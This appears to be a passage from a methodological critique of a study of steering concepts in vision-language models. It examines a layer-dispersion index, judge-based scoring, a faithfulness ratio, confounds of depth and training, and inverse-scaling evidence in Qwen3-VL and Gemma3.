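The DUI reflects a share of the layers, and the larger models have more of them. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the language model has 36 layers at 8 billion parameters and 64 at 32 billion. Multiplying the DUI by the number of layers gives a rough equivalent in layers. For entities in Qwen3-VL, this rises from about 3 to 5, and for styles from about 6 to 10. Both categories count as more localized in the larger model, although steering works at more layers there. Abstract concepts go from about 11 layers to 26, so their spread increases by either measure. (Deng and colleagues must have used a slightly different version of the Gini coefficient, because 0.012 is lower than the formula above allows for a model with 34 layers. The usual correction for small samples would change 3 and 5 layers to 4 and 6.)

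The judge can also inflate the DUI. If the original description already contained the concept, GPT-4o was told to count a success when the steered description kept it. Such successes need no steering and can occur at every layer. If steering works at only one layer of 36, where it adds 30 percentage points, the DUI is 0.03. If the judge also credits 10 per cent of the descriptions at every layer, the DUI rises to 0.93. Such inflation is more likely for abstract concepts and emotions, because the prompts asked for the picture's deep meaning or emotional atmosphere and the criteria are looser. In a published example of steering towards "ancient", the description of a cat changed from fluffy to "majestic".

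Other measurements give different locations for concepts. For each picture, Deng and colleagues found the layer at which the description came closest in meaning to the target. These layers clustered near the end of the model for abstract concepts, while for entities in Gemma3 4B they peaked at layers 19 and 33. The DUI also depends on which effect it summarizes. One such effect is the logit boost, the factor by which steering multiplies the exponential of the target word's score. Its DUI is between 0.82 and 0.98 for every category and model, so entities are not localized by this measure.

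The logit boost poorly predicts what a model writes, because a word's softmax probability depends on its score relative to those of other words. For abstract concepts in Gemma3 4B, the boost was below 1 even at the best layer, although up to 30 per cent of the descriptions counted as successes. When Deng and colleagues subtracted entity vectors instead of adding them, the models mentioned the objects less often, but the logit boost for the objects' names rose to between a million and a hundred million.

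The increase in DUI for abstract concepts is nevertheless the most consistent result. It appears in both model families, whether DUI is computed from success, similarity in meaning or the logit boost. The increase shows that steering has an effect at a larger share of layers, but not that the model stores the concept there. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so steering can work well at several layers even if only one later layer uses the concept.

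### Whether a strength of 1 means the same thing

Comparing peak success also assumes that a strength of 1 intervenes equally strongly in every model. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested this assumption in text-only language models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the length of the raw steering vector ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size.

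With raw vectors, a fixed layer and the probability of the target's first token as the measure, steering appeared to improve steadily with size. Wu and colleagues then scaled each vector to a fixed fraction c of the activation's length,

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

and chose the layer and c using some of the concepts before testing on the rest. Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. The effect, measured as the change in log-probability of the target relative to a control, grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. That interval leaves room for a moderate increase. Raw units were only part of the problem, since correcting the units, the measure or the choice of layer was enough to remove the apparent trend.

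Deng and colleagues reported the best layer for each model instead of using a fixed one, but they chose it using the test pictures, and the larger models had more layers to choose from. They also found that success levelled off at a strength of about 1, which makes the choice of strength less arbitrary. Results at a single strength can't show whether success levels off at the same point in all six models, which matters for comparing them.

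Results from text-only models are also mixed on whether larger models are easier to steer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that larger models were harder to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts, out of 23, rose from 5 in the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia to 9 in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, but levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

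### A ratio that is close to 1 by construction

Deng and colleagues make a more direct claim about linearity in an appendix, where they conclude that concept representations become more linear as models grow. Their evidence is a ratio they call faithfulness:

ρ = change in the target word's score from steering / change from the real concept.

The ratio's numerator compares pictures without the concept before and after steering, and its denominator compares pictures with and without the concept. The ratio rose with model size in seven of the eight comparisons. For abstract concepts, it rose from 0.82 to 0.88 in Qwen3-VL and stayed at 0.84 in Gemma3.

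A high ratio need not mean that the concept is linear. At the final layer, the score of word y is u(y) · h, if one ignores normalisation. Over the 100 pairs used to compute v, the real concept changes the total score by

Σ u(y) · [h(with) − h(without)] = 100 u(y) · v.

Adding v to each of the 100 activations without the concept also changes the total by 100 u(y) · v. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, even if the differences for individual pairs point in unrelated directions. At earlier layers, the ratio can differ from 1 because non-linear layers come between the vector and the score. A rise in ρ there could mean that the later layers respond more linearly to this particular change, but it would not show that a linear probe can detect the concept more accurately.

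### Depth, width and training

Deng and colleagues call greater depth "indispensable" for encoding abstract concepts, but their two pairs of models cannot isolate its effect. The Qwen3 language models also differ in width, with 32 attention heads per layer at 8 billion parameters and 64 at 32 billion. The Qwen Team also used larger models to help train its lightweight ones (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Both sizes start from the same pretrained SigLIP2 image encoder, but the team then trained the encoder together with the rest of each model, so the final encoders differ.

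Gemma3 offers a cleaner comparison of the language models because its 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions share one frozen encoder with 417 million parameters (Gemma Team, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Differences between them must therefore arise after the encoder. But the larger model was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion, so either more training or more layers could explain the changes. Gemma3 is also the family in which entities and emotions did not become more localized.

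Two sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law. Testing the effect of depth would require several models with the same width, encoder and training data.

### Questions on which larger models do worse

If larger models do encode complex concepts better, one might expect them to answer more questions about pictures correctly. They usually do, but with many exceptions. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 29,386 questions to each of 19 VLMs from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma3. For each pair of sizes within a family and each category of question, they computed

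net = questions only the smaller model got right − questions only the larger model got right.

A comparison counted as inverse scaling, meaning worse performance at a larger size, when the category had at least 20 questions and the net was at least 5. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6 per cent). The larger model was ahead in 74.8 per cent.

Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance, because Saxena and colleagues selected them from thousands of comparisons, and only 133 had a p-value below 0.05 even before correcting for the number of comparisons. However, 13 categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families. Some of the largest reversals occurred in the same model pairs that Deng and colleagues steered. Qwen3-VL 8B beat the 32B version by 22.6 percentage points on questions that require combining several views of a scene. Only the smaller model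 answered 38 of these questions correctly, and only the larger one answered another 8 correctly. Gemma3 4B beat 27B by 39.4 percentage points on 71 questions about basic economics.

Most of the accuracy curves rise and fall instead of declining steadily. In the three model families with more than two sizes, only 9 of 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models met the criteria. When Saxena and colleagues asked both models in each of the 375 cases to reason step by step, the median net fell from 8 to 0, and 96 cases still met the threshold. Part of this apparent improvement came from the smaller model becoming less accurate, which happened in 251 cases.

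### Questions that resist scale

A different group of questions stays hard at almost every size. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 InternVL and Qwen-VL models on high-resolution pictures, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the image size from 224 pixels to 8K and fitted

error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of visual tokens it receives, and e∞ is the error that would remain if both grew without limit. The fits explained about 90 per cent of the variance in error.

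Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through each of five model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. In 30.7 per cent of them, average accuracy stayed below 20 per cent. The share was 42.2 per cent for reasoning questions and 26.5 per cent for perception questions. They describe these low-accuracy questions as wrong at every scale, although a model could get one right in nearly a fifth of the settings. Guessing among four answer options would score higher, so the models probably favour a particular wrong answer, or the answer key is wrong.

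Scale affected many of these trajectories. The probability of the right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1 per cent of the trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8 per cent between the quarter of settings with the least compute and the quarter with the most. InternVL cuts pictures into a limited number of tiles, and raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left that number unchanged for 70.2 per cent of the questions. For this family, "every scale" therefore includes little variation in visual detail.

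### Why answers do not reveal linearity

Accuracy on questions depends on what information the encoder preserves, how the language model represents it, whether later layers use it, and how the prompt is worded. Linear readability concerns only how the language model represents the information. The hypothetical accuracies below, in per cent, show how linear readability and accuracy on questions can move in opposite directions.

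| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Larger model A | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Larger model B | 70 | 90 | 85 |

Model A gives worse answers than the smaller model, even though the concept is easier to read linearly in model A. In model B, the concept is harder to read linearly, but the model uses it better through non-linear processing. Both mismatches occur in real models. InternVL3.5 answered at chance about a truck's blinkers, although a probe could read them almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-VL 72B solved far more Bongard problems than a linear classifier on its last layer.

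Steering results cannot fill the gap, because steering works only if a direction also affects the words the model writes. In Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model, Billa found that a small non-linear network could recover the right answer from a middle layer for most prompts in all five groups tested, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked in later layers, where the answer could also be read using the model's output vectors. The tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction to this readout, found the answers two to five layers earlier but still not as early as the non-linear network did, so Billa attributes the difference to non-linear encoding. Billa also notes that the main measure tests alignment with the model's output vectors, not linear readability in general.

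The 22.6-point reversal between Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B would be a good test case. Researchers could train linear and non-linear probes on both models' activations for the same multi-view questions, keeping the individual patches. If both probes did equally well in the two models, the larger model would have the information but fail to use it. If only the linear probe did worse in the larger model, the information would be encoded less linearly there. If both probes did worse, some of the information would probably have been lost.
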